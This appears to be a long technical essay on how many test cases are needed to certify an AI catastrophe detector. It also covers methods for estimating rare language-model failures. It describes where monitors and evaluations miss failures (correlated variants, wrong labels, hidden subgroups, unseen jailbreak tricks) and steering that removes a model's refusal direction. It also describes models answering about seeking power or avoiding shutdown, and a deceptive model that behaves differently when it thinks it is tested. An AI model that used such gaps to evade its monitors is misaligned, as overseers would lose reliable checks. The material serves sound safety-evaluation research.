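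Kaur argues that safety benchmarks have some value, and the first two columns of the table justify that position. A clean AdvBench result cuts the odds of a 1% failure rate, relative to 0.5%, by a factor of nearly 14. Kaur also finds that with 520 prompts, a clean result carries more evidence than a single failure when p is above about 0.13%. Above about 0.27%, even a single failure is evidence for the lower rate. At p = 1%, for example, one would expect about five failures, so seeing only one is reassuring. At p = 10^-5, however, one failure carries about 266 times as much evidence as a clean result.

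Kaur then audited eight evaluation suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven are each large enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result. None is large enough to make the chance that low for a model with a 0.1% failure rate, which would pass AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time. Comparing two models is harder. The chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% ranges from 15% to 59% across the suites, and an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

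A test without failures on AdvBench gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or 2.2 nines, and one on the largest suite gives 0.14%, or just under three. The audit used only the number of items in each suite, although the suites measure different things. XSTest, for example, mainly tests whether models refuse harmless requests. But no other feature of a suite could make up for having less than a hundredth of the items it needs.

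The formula also covers adaptive testing, in which testers choose each attempt based on the previous ones. The whole campaign then counts as one trial, because attempts that build on one another are not independent. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failed campaign cuts the odds ninefold, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would at a failure rate of 0.1%. A failed campaign provides little evidence when the testers break nearly every system they try. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, even five failed campaigns cut the odds less than eightfold.

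These rates are illustrations. Measuring q₁ requires a system already known to be unsafe. For five nines, that means a detector known to miss about one catastrophe in 100,000, and developers could not identify such a detector without the large test they wanted to avoid. They could deliberately make a detector ignore one narrow kind of catastrophe, but testers might find this planted weakness much more or less easily than a natural one.

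### Flight software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test flight software that is allowed a 10^-9 probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this limit fails about once in 10^10 hours, so the first failure would take an average of 1,141,550 years to appear with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Reliably distinguishing this software from software ten times as likely to fail would require running the test until the third failure, which would take an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies.

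The two NASA researchers also examined two apparent shortcuts that a detector's developers might try. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. Developers who patch every miss they find would face the same difficulty, because the remaining misses would seldom occur.

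The other shortcut is redundancy. Demonstrating 2.5 nines takes only about 950 clean cases per detector, and a pair of such detectors would have five nines if their misses were independent. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. To show that two detectors jointly miss at most one catastrophe in 100,000, developers have to test them as a pair, which again takes 300,000 cases.

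Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that seldom receives inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. A catastrophe detector fits because catastrophic outputs occur about three times a day in the running example. If each test case took ten seconds, a hundred copies of the detector would finish 300,000 cases in under nine hours. The obstacle for a detector's developers is a lack of genuine catastrophic cases with reliable labels, rather than the time that made the test impossible for flight software.

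A long record of success also reveals surprisingly little about the future. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Likewise, a detector that has caught 1,000 catastrophes in a row has about a 50% chance of catching all of the next 1,000, which is the number that occur in one year in the running example. After 300,000 catches in a row, the chance of catching every catastrophe rises to 99.7% over the next year and 75% over the next century.

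Littlewood and Strigini report that draft guidance from the early 1990s for British nuclear plants prohibited assuming a probability of failure on demand below 10^-4 for safety-critical software. Designers who needed greater reliability had to add separate safety mechanisms. A reactor's shutdown system resembles a detector in that both must respond correctly on the rare occasions they are needed. The running example requires one more nine than that guidance would have accepted.

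*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, contains the best-known version of the argument. In it, Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to prove they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the vehicles would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

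Measuring a rate takes much more driving than putting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would have to observe 96 deaths to estimate the vehicles' death rate to within 20%, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles and 400 years of driving. A comparable estimate of a detector's miss rate near 10^-5 would take 96 misses, or about 9.6 million catastrophic cases, so developers who ask for five nines can realistically hope only to put an upper limit on the miss rate.

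### How much a prior belief contributes

Bayesian statisticians reasonably reply that developers know more about a detector than its test results. They know how they built it and how earlier versions performed, and ignoring this would waste information. They can express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of m before the test, and then update it with the results.

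The usual choice is a beta distribution, because updating it is simple. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and b, then after n clean cases the second parameter becomes b + n, and the probability that m is at most 10^-5 is

1 − (1 − 10^-5)^(b+n).

With b = 1, every value of m is equally likely beforehand, and reaching 95% takes about 300,000 clean cases, the same as under the rule of three. A larger b shortens the test.

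| b | Confidence in five nines before the test | Clean cases needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 200,000 |
| 200,000 | 86% | 100,000 |
| 290,000 | 94.5% | 10,000 |

A prior with parameter b has the same effect as adding b − 1 imaginary cases without a failure. In the last row, 10,000 real cases raise the confidence from 94.5% to 95%, so nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini found the same effect. In their example, an observer who had seen a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure could give it an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they had given it a 46% chance before the test.

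Other priors can make the test far too short. Suppose developers assume a 50% chance that the detector is perfect and spread the other 50% evenly over all miss rates from 0 to 1. After only 18 clean cases, they would be 95% sure of five nines. This happens because the even spread puts almost all of its probability on terrible detectors, which 18 clean cases are enough to rule out. Only about 0.1% of that probability goes to miss rates between 10^-5 and 10^-3, the range of a good but inadequate detector.

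A strong prior is legitimate if the developers have good grounds for it, most obviously a record of similar detectors built in the same way. Even if ten such detectors had all reached five nines, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give the next one only an 11 in 12 chance of doing so, and nobody has shown that even one detector has reached five nines.

The Bayesian approach requires fewer clean cases than the rule of three may suggest, because the tolerated rate t is an average. The running example requires only that the expected value of m be 10^-5, and with b = 1, about 100,000 clean cases achieve this. Small tests are also good at excluding high miss rates. In the earlier example, engineers were 99% sure that m was 10^-5 but gave a 1% chance to 10^-2, which accounted for nearly all the expected misses. A clean test of 1,000 representative cases would reduce that 1% to less than one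 in two million. It would not change the chance that the cases are unrepresentative, which is much harder to reduce.

### Assuming the least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference tries to limit the influence of the prior, so that a convenient choice of distribution doesn't decide the result. As *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method then finds the prior that fits those beliefs but supports the claim least.

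Suppose an assessor will say only that the detector has a 90% chance of having at least six nines, and wants to be 95% sure that it has at least five. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at a failure rate of exactly 10^-6 and the other 10% just above 10^-5, where a bad detector is hardest to detect. The odds in favour of five nines start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 83,000 cases without a failure. If the assessor gives six nines only a 50% chance, the test needs about 327,000 such cases, more than the rule of three requires.

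*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also applies this method to *Driving to Safety*. In one example, prior evidence lowers the requirement from 275 million miles without a death to 69 million. In another, which assumes 43 deaths during testing, the conservative method requires about 5 billion miles, more than RAND's approach does.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) measures how much the number of successful tests required can depend on the shape of the prior. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, a program needs 4,602 successes in a row to have a 99% chance of 46 more. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probability that this prior puts in each of three ranges, and looked for the least favourable prior with the same three probabilities. The requirement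 rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 successes, depending on where they drew the boundaries. Treating every failure rate as equally likely, which most people would consider neutral, had therefore removed about nine-tenths of this requirement.

The method adds no evidence, however. Salako and Muhammad conclude that for ultra-high reliability, even the partial beliefs it uses must be strong enough to heavily influence the result. The method shows that the conclusion depends on the 90% in the example above, but someone still has to justify that figure.

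### Testing again after a miss

When a test finds a miss, developers will naturally correct the detector and start again. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that it is more conservative to keep the old results and assume that the correction changed nothing. In their example with the neutral prior, one failure raises the number of cases required from 4,602 to 9,229. Under some conservative priors, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure.

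Repeating the test on new cases also gives a poor detector more chances to pass. If its miss rate is exactly 10^-5 and none of the corrections helps, each test of 300,000 new cases has a 5% chance of finding no misses. Over 20 attempts, the detector has a 64% chance of passing at least once. Reusing the old cases would be worse, because developers have already corrected the detector on them.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated systems that had to be certified 24 times, some of them with a failure rate right at the permitted limit. Running the same test each time wrongly certified at least one of these systems in 23% of the simulated histories. Halving the permitted error at each attempt reduced this to 1%, but then only 21% of the acceptable systems passed. Developers who update a detector every month would have to choose between these two problems, or pay for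 larger tests.

### When the cases are variants of one another

The rule of three requires independent cases. Developers won't write 300,000 test cases from scratch, so they are likely to write a few and have a language model produce variants. If the detector recognises a request for a nerve agent, it will probably also recognise the same request in other words, so the second catch adds little information.

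Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect. If the cases come in families of g variants and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, the effective number of cases is roughly

n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ).

Kaur points out that when test cases come in families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, a test provides as much evidence as 29% of that number of independent cases. Suppose developers write 1,000 cases and make 300 variants of each. At the same correlation, the 300,000 cases provide as much evidence as about 9,700 independent ones, so a clean result demonstrates 3.5 nines instead of five. If every variant in a family always gives the same result, the test provides as much evidence as 1,000 cases, and a clean result demonstrates 2.5 nines.

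Developers cannot learn ρ from a clean test, because every result is the same. They might estimate ρ from the detector's scores, or from an easier test in which the detector misses some cases, but the correlation among very rare misses could differ. The formula is also an approximation, so Kaur recommends reporting the exact bound for the nominal number of cases alongside a bound from a model that includes the correlation.

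Published results rarely include enough detail for either. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful responses and cases. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

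### When some labels are wrong

A test of five nines also needs extremely accurate labels. If 1% of the cases labeled catastrophic are actually harmless, a perfect detector will pass them. A test of 300,000 cases will then count 3,000 correct passes as misses, and the detector will appear to have only two nines.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a way to certify a model with an imperfect AI judge. People label a small set of cases to measure the judge's errors, and the judge then labels a much larger set. Let v be the chance that the judge reports a real failure, and w the chance that it reports a failure where there was none. A true failure rate of m then produces a reported rate of

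w + (v − w)m.

The test compares the reported rate with this value and adds a safety margin for the uncertainty in v and w. Taking a judge's labels at face value can lead to certifying an unsafe system, and the margin keeps the chance of that below a chosen limit.

The method suits much higher failure rates than a catastrophe detector's. Its main illustration certifies a failure rate below 25%, using 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. With a judge that has v = 90% and w = 1%, the reported rate would be 1% for a flawless detector and 1.00089% for one with a miss rate of 10^-5. To tell these apart, developers must know w to within a few parts in a million. By the formula of Feng and colleagues, a flawless detector would need about 340 million human labels to have an even chance of passing, even with unlimited judge labels. That is over a thousand times the 300,000 human labels that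 would be enough without a judge.

Developers can avoid most of this increase by having people check every miss the judge reports. This removes false reports, so w is close to zero, and a judge that recognises 90% of real misses raises the requirement only from 300,000 cases to about 333,000. The judge can still overlook the same catastrophes as the detector. If both overlook the same 1%, the judge labels those outputs harmless and the test records no misses, even though the detector's true miss rate is 1%. This is a serious possibility when both are language models, since they tend to make the same errors.

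### When a good average hides a weak group

Even with independent cases and perfect labels, an audit measures only the average failure rate. In another simulation, deVadoss gave a system a failure rate of 2% on 99% of cases and 15% on the remaining 1%, a subgroup that therefore failed at three times the permitted limit of 5%. Because the average was only 2.13%, larger audits were more likely to certify the system. An audit of 400 cases certified it 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 certified it almost always.

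An audit of 400 contains about four cases from the subgroup, far too few to judge it. deVadoss calculated that certifying the subgroup would take 312 of its cases. An audit that samples each subgroup in proportion to its size would need 312/0.01 = 31,200 cases to include that many. The simulation used no real AI system, but the result follows from arithmetic.

Proportional sampling makes the total this large. If developers know which subgroup to worry about, they can test 312 of its cases directly. A catastrophe detector's developers could likewise test each known kind of catastrophe separately, but they would need 15 million clean cases to demonstrate five nines for each of 50 kinds. To be 95% sure of all 50 bounds at once, they would need about 35 million.

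A test provides no evidence about the kinds of cases it leaves out, however many other cases it includes. Kaur states more generally that a clean result on one distribution of cases puts no limit on the failure rate under another, unless something links the two. The paper also found that the prompts in two popular benchmarks resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled ordinary users' requests. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but there is no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

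Developers with a budget of 300,000 cases could give 6,000 to each of the 50 kinds. If the detector caught every case, they would have demonstrated five nines for that mix of catastrophes, but only 3.3 nines for any single kind. The lower figure applies when an attacker can choose the kind.

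## Estimating model failures too rare to observe

The number of nines a detector needs depends on the base rate π, and developers cannot measure a π of 10^-9 by sampling outputs and counting the bad ones. By the rule of three, they would need three billion outputs without a failure to put the upper bound at 10^-9. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) finds that plain sampling requires too many samples to be practical even for failure rates near 10^-5. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to estimate failure rates far below 1/n from n samples. Their methods use extra information, such as how close each prompt came to causing a failure, or how a less safe version of the same model fails.

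All of them estimate P(C(M(x))), the rate at which the model M produces outputs that the detector C flags. This rate gives information about π rather than the miss rate m, but each tenfold reduction in π that developers can establish lowers the detector's requirement by one nine.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

A model's failures depend on chance both because users send unpredictable prompts and because the model selects its words partly at random. This random selection means the same prompt can produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a prompt x, written p(x), as the chance that x produces the harmful behaviour. A test that draws one answer per prompt records only whether that answer was harmful, while the elicitation probability distinguishes a prompt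 that produces harmful behaviour once in 100 attempts from one that does so once in a billion.

Most of the danger often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probability p(x), and a larger deployment will contain more extreme prompts. Let Q(n) be the threshold that p(x) exceeds for one prompt in n. Developers who test 1,000 prompts can estimate Q(1,000) directly, but they need Q(n) at deployment scale, where n is in the millions or billions.

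Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and heatwaves, offers a way to extrapolate. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of only three families of distributions, almost whatever distribution the draws came from. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, fits the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

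which rises with p. Far out in the tail of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is a straight line:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

Setting the share to 1/n gives the forecast, −(ln n + b)/a, which is the score that corresponds to Q(n).

The reason for expecting a Gumbel distribution is an analogy with training. A language model's error falls predictably as developers use more computation to optimise it. Picking the worst of n prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so the worst score may rise predictably with n too. The analogy makes the straight line plausible but does not prove it.

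Developers score every evaluation prompt, take the ten highest scores, and use each score's rank to estimate the share of prompts that score above it. They then fit a line through the ten points by least squares and extend it.

A line through two points illustrates the method. Suppose that among 1,000 prompts the tenth highest elicitation probability is 10^-6 and the highest is 10^-4. About one prompt in 100 then reaches 10^-6, and about one in 1,000 reaches 10^-4. Along the line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor, here 4/6, so p rises from 10^-6 to 10^-4, then to 10^-2.67, 10^-1.78 and so on. The last column repeats the calculation with a highest value of 3.2 × 10^-5 instead of 10^-4.

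| Number of prompts (n) | Q(n) if the highest of 1,000 is 10^-4 | Q(n) if it is 3.2 × 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.003% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| 1 billion | 45% | 16% |

No prompt in the evaluation had more than a one in 10,000 chance of producing harm, yet the line predicts that the worst of a billion prompts would have almost a one in two chance. A single evaluation prompt also makes the two columns differ by a factor of five or six at 100,000 prompts. A line through ten points varies less, but it still depends heavily on which prompts are in the test.

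Averaging the first curve over all prompts gives a failure rate of about 1.3 × 10^-6 per prompt, and about 90% of that comes from prompts rarer than one in 1,000. If all the prompts were attempts to extract dangerous information, and one user message in 1,000 were such an attempt, π would be about 1.3 × 10^-9, close to the running example. The second curve would give about 3 × 10^-10.

### How accurate the forecasts were

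Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological hazards. For each chemical or hazard, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract the information. The researchers then calculated the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku or the base version of either would reply with one fixed harmful sentence. This calculation takes a single pass through the model and no sampling, because a model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

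The forecasts used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. They were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A minority of very large errors raised the average, since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Larger evaluation sets improved accuracy, and 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten.

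The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, against 72% for the bell curve. Overestimating is the better error, since an underestimate could lead developers to release a dangerous model.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. They used the probability of one telling keyword instead of a whole sentence, and their forecasts were within a factor of about six on average, even though no such prompt had appeared in the evaluation. Forecasts from the bell curve were off by a factor of several thousand, because a modest error in the height of the tail produces a huge error in the number of prompts beyond a threshold.

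A fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm because a model can give the same information in many other words. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checking whether each answer contained the keyword. The forecasts for the worst prompt were now within a factor of 1.5 on average. In some cases, a deployment prompt succeeded more than half the time although no evaluation prompt had. The forecasts predicted 75% of these cases.

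The method also worked when nobody was attacking the model. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a company writes for its application) and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by about 0.05 on average. But when they averaged over groups of ten questions, the method did no better than the bell curve.

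None of these forecasts reached more than three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set. Developers who tested a million prompts would have to extrapolate six orders of magnitude to forecast the running example's 10^12 outputs. Jones and colleagues expect longer extrapolations to work because each tenfold increase extends the line on the graph only a little, but checking this would take millions to billions of prompts.

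### Where the straight line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case in which the forecast fails even when it extrapolates much less far. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 prompts, and the actual value was almost 100 times the forecast.

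They trace the errors to three causes, including noise and curvature. The forecasts are noisy because ten points determine the line. With the usual way of estimating ranks, this noise makes forecasts slightly too high on average, which fits the overestimates that Jones and colleagues saw. Curvature makes the forecast too low if scores climb faster than a straight line as prompts get rarer, and too high if they climb more slowly.

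The most dangerous cause is a kind of prompt that the evaluation set does not contain. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million uses a trick that nearly always works. An evaluation of a million prompts would almost certainly not include it, and the other prompts would contain no hint of it, so no way of drawing the line could correct for it. The trick alone would raise π by about 10^-8, ten times the running example's entire base rate, and a year's traffic of 10^12 prompts would include it about 10,000 times.

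Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it until its dangerous prompts do follow a straight line. They tried this on a model instructed never to reveal a password. The training cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold on passwords the model had not trained on, and made the worst leaks far less likely. But in a version of the training without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest leak probability rose from 0.11 to over 0.5, because a model can become more predictable by failing more often. Their main method therefore blocks any training signal that would raise a prompt's risk. They still warn that a model trained to lower a score may do so without becoming safer, and recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

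### Sampling from a less safe model

The forecast uses elicitation probabilities as inputs, and measuring these for realistic harms takes many samples. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, plain sampling takes about a million answers to estimate that rate to within 10%. Importance sampling can greatly reduce that number. Developers draw answers from a version of the model that misbehaves often, then weight each answer to correct for the change of model.

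Let P_M(y) be the probability that M gives the answer y to a prompt, and P_U(y) the probability that an unsafe version U gives it. With C(y) equal to 1 for a flagged answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers drawn from U is

p ≈ (1/k) Σ C(yᵢ) × P_M(yᵢ)/P_U(yᵢ).

Suppose M gives a harmful answer with probability 10^-4 and U gives the same answer with probability 0.5. Each harmful answer from U then has a weight of 10^-4/0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of 100 answers from U are harmful, the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/100 = 10^-4, which is correct. The typical error of this estimate is 10%, and sampling from M directly would take about a million answers to match it.

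Real savings are much smaller, because there are many harmful answers and U does not produce them in the same proportions as M. Suppose that M gives two kinds of harmful answer, A with probability 9 × 10^-5 and B with probability 10^-5, while U gives A only 1% of the time and B 49% of the time. A sample of 100 answers from U has a 37% chance of containing no A answers. The estimate is then about 10^-5, a tenth of the true value, and developers cannot detect the error from the sample. If U never gives A, the estimate stays at 10^-5 however many samples developers draw.

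Whether the method works therefore depends on the choice of U. Angell and colleagues build U by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. They average the activity over harmful requests and separately over harmless ones, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of the activity along this direction makes the model comply more often.

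A heavily steered model complies readily but generates very different text from M, so the weights vary wildly. To bring it closer to M, Angell and colleagues mix its probabilities for each next token with M's own, which also ensures that U can produce anything M can. They can also use U to generate only the opening of an answer and M to generate the rest. The later tokens are then sampled with M's own probabilities, so they cancel out of the weight. An automatic search on a tenth of the prompts chooses the steering strength, the mixing proportion and the point where M takes over.

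They started with 313 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's safety training). A separate model judged the answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
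| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge may have flagged some of these answers wrongly. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would report a harmful answer for 63% of the requests even if the model never gave one. It reported one for only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo, which suggests that its false-positive rate is lower. If its false flags were spread evenly, that rate would be at most about 2 × 10^-5 on Olmo's answers.

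Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 plain samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of about 10^-4 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 plain samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to ordinary questions, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

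With a twentyfold saving in samples, the same number of answers can measure a failure rate 1.3 nines lower. If the saving held at π = 10^-9, collecting the equivalent of ten observed failures would take 500 million answers instead of 10 billion. The saving might be larger for such rare failures, but nobody has been able to check. One estimate for Phi-4 is 5 × 10^-12, and confirming it by plain sampling would take trillions of answers.

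### Extending a trend between two models

Francisco Pernice of MIT and Santiago Aranguri of the AI company Goodfire also start from a less safe model, but they work with next-token scores instead of weights. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026), they blend the scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version with the refusal direction removed. A setting α controls the blend, from α = 0 for the unsafe version to α = 1 for the original. They found that once compliance is below 50%, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. Developers can measure the rate at lower values of α, where harmful answers are common, and extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate. If compliance fell from 40% at α = 0.4 to 4% at α = 0.6, for example, the line would reach 0.04% at α = 1.

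Pernice and Aranguri took prompts with no harmful answer in 100 attempts and tested how well each method could tell those with at least one in 100,000 attempts from those with none. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 10 to 20 of Angell and colleagues, because the test is easier. A method can do well on it by ranking prompts correctly, even if it gets every probability wrong by the same factor. Pernice and Aranguri's method also beat importance sampling, but they drew its samples directly from the unsafe version, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to improve it.

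Importance sampling gives the right answer on average whenever U can produce everything M can. Extrapolating along a straight line can give the wrong answer even then, as a commenter on the report showed with an invented example. Suppose the original model calls a user a buffoon once in 100,000 answers and a numbskull once in a million, while the unsafe version often says "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". Blending in the unsafe version makes only "numbskull" more common, so the line gives a rate of one insult in a million, but the true rate is eleven in a million. Developers of a catastrophe detector would face the same problem if the unsafe version caused different catastrophes from the model they plan to release.

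In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare outputs without using a second model. They adapt a technique that physicists use to study rare changes in molecules. It starts from a text by the model, cuts it at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours texts with more of the rare property. Repeating this many times produces texts that would almost never occur by chance, and combining runs that favour the property more or less strongly gives the probability of each. The paper presents this as a general framework for defining a rare event, estimating its probability, and studying the examples found. They tested it on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, measuring how often a story is very hard to read. They expect that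 applying it to industry-scale models will require many experts working together.

### Estimates down to one in a billion

The lowest probabilities that anyone has checked against real counts come from a much simpler task. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs* (ARC, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a given token the top choice of a language model with one, two or four layers. The true probabilities ranged from 10^-9 to 10^-5. The researchers measured them with about four billion samples, but each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

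The methods fell into two families. Importance sampling searched for inputs that make the token more likely, then corrected the estimate for having favoured those inputs. Activation extrapolation modelled the network's internal activity. Its best version split the activity into two parts, treated them as independent, and paired every sample of one part with every sample of the other. With 65,000 samples of each part, this produced more than four billion artificial combinations, enough to include events that none of the real samples contained.

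Importance sampling performed best, and both families of methods beat plain sampling. ARC remained more interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure, which is sometimes infeasible. For example, SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns any input into what looks like a random string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives one particular string is infeasible, but the probability that a random input gives it is easy to estimate as 2^-256. ARC hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in the same way, from the structure of the model. If an action is catastrophic only when 20 internal features are active together, and each is active 1% of the time, the estimate is 0.01^20, or 10^-40, assuming the features are independent. If one hidden cause, such as a plan to do harm, activates all 20, the true probability could be close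 to 1%.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to ARC's task with a method called splitting. It breaks a rare event into a series of steps that are each fairly likely. Let s measure how close a sample comes to the event, and let L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K be rising levels, the last of which is the event itself. Then

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

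Nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten, multiply to a probability of 10^-9. At every step, the method keeps the samples that passed the level, copies them, and varies the copies without letting them fall below it. With 1,000 independent samples per step, the final estimate would have a typical error of about 28%. Plain sampling would need 12 billion samples to match that.

Splitting needs a score that rises gradually on the way to failure. Such a score was easy to get on ARC's task because the researchers could measure how far the token was from being the model's top choice. A detector that gives almost every harmless output the lowest score would provide no intermediate levels for splitting to use.

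Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depends on how one scores mistakes. ARC's scoring rule charges an estimate

R − ln R − 1,

where R is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero costs an infinite amount, and importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. ARC dealt with this by adjusting all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which developers would not have in practice. The new rule puts a finite price on zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

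When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, splitting performed best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized more, ARC's activation method performed best because it tends to overestimate. The second scoring is more appropriate for developers who must decide how many nines a detector needs. An estimate of π that is ten times too low leaves the detector one nine short and lets through ten times the tolerated number of catastrophes, while one that is ten times too high only makes the detector more expensive than necessary.

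These experiments were much simpler than catastrophe detection. Their inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and their outputs were single tokens, which a simple filter could block. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification. They also report that a method from a 2026 paper by a group including Christiano and Hilton can outperform sampling without drawing any samples, but so far only on untrained networks with random weights.

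### Catastrophes that the detector does not recognise

Every method counts what C flags, so even a perfect estimate differs from π. One reason is that it leaves out the catastrophes C misses. If a model produces 1,000 catastrophic outputs a year and C misses half of them, a perfect estimate would imply 500, or none if C misses them all. More samples or a better extrapolation would not change this.

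False flags, on the other hand, keep the estimate from falling much below the judge's false-positive rate. At π = 10^-9, a judge with a false-positive rate of 2 × 10^-5 would raise 20,000 false flags for every true one, so the flag rate would be almost useless for estimating how often catastrophes occur. People could practically check some of the flagged answers, because importance sampling produces hundreds of examples rather than billions, but they would have to be able to recognise a catastrophe.

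Developers could also apply these methods to the detector. Pernice and Aranguri note that their method works for any test an output can pass or fail. For example, an output could fail if the detector lets it through but a slower judge that uses more compute flags it. The rate of such failures estimates πm, the rate of missed catastrophes, which must be no more than 10^-14 in the running example. This would measure the detector's misses, which ordinary tests of the model do not. It would still leave out catastrophes that both the detector and the judge miss, and two language models often miss the same things.

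### Whether a harmful model would slip

The Alignment Research Center replies that developers would not need an accurate estimate of π to identify a deceptive model, the case it worries about most. Such a model has to judge whether it is being tested, and it will sometimes judge wrongly. Even if it fools the detector nearly every time, the detector may catch it once in a trillion attempts. A benign model would almost never slip in this way, so the estimate would only need to be good enough to tell the two apart.

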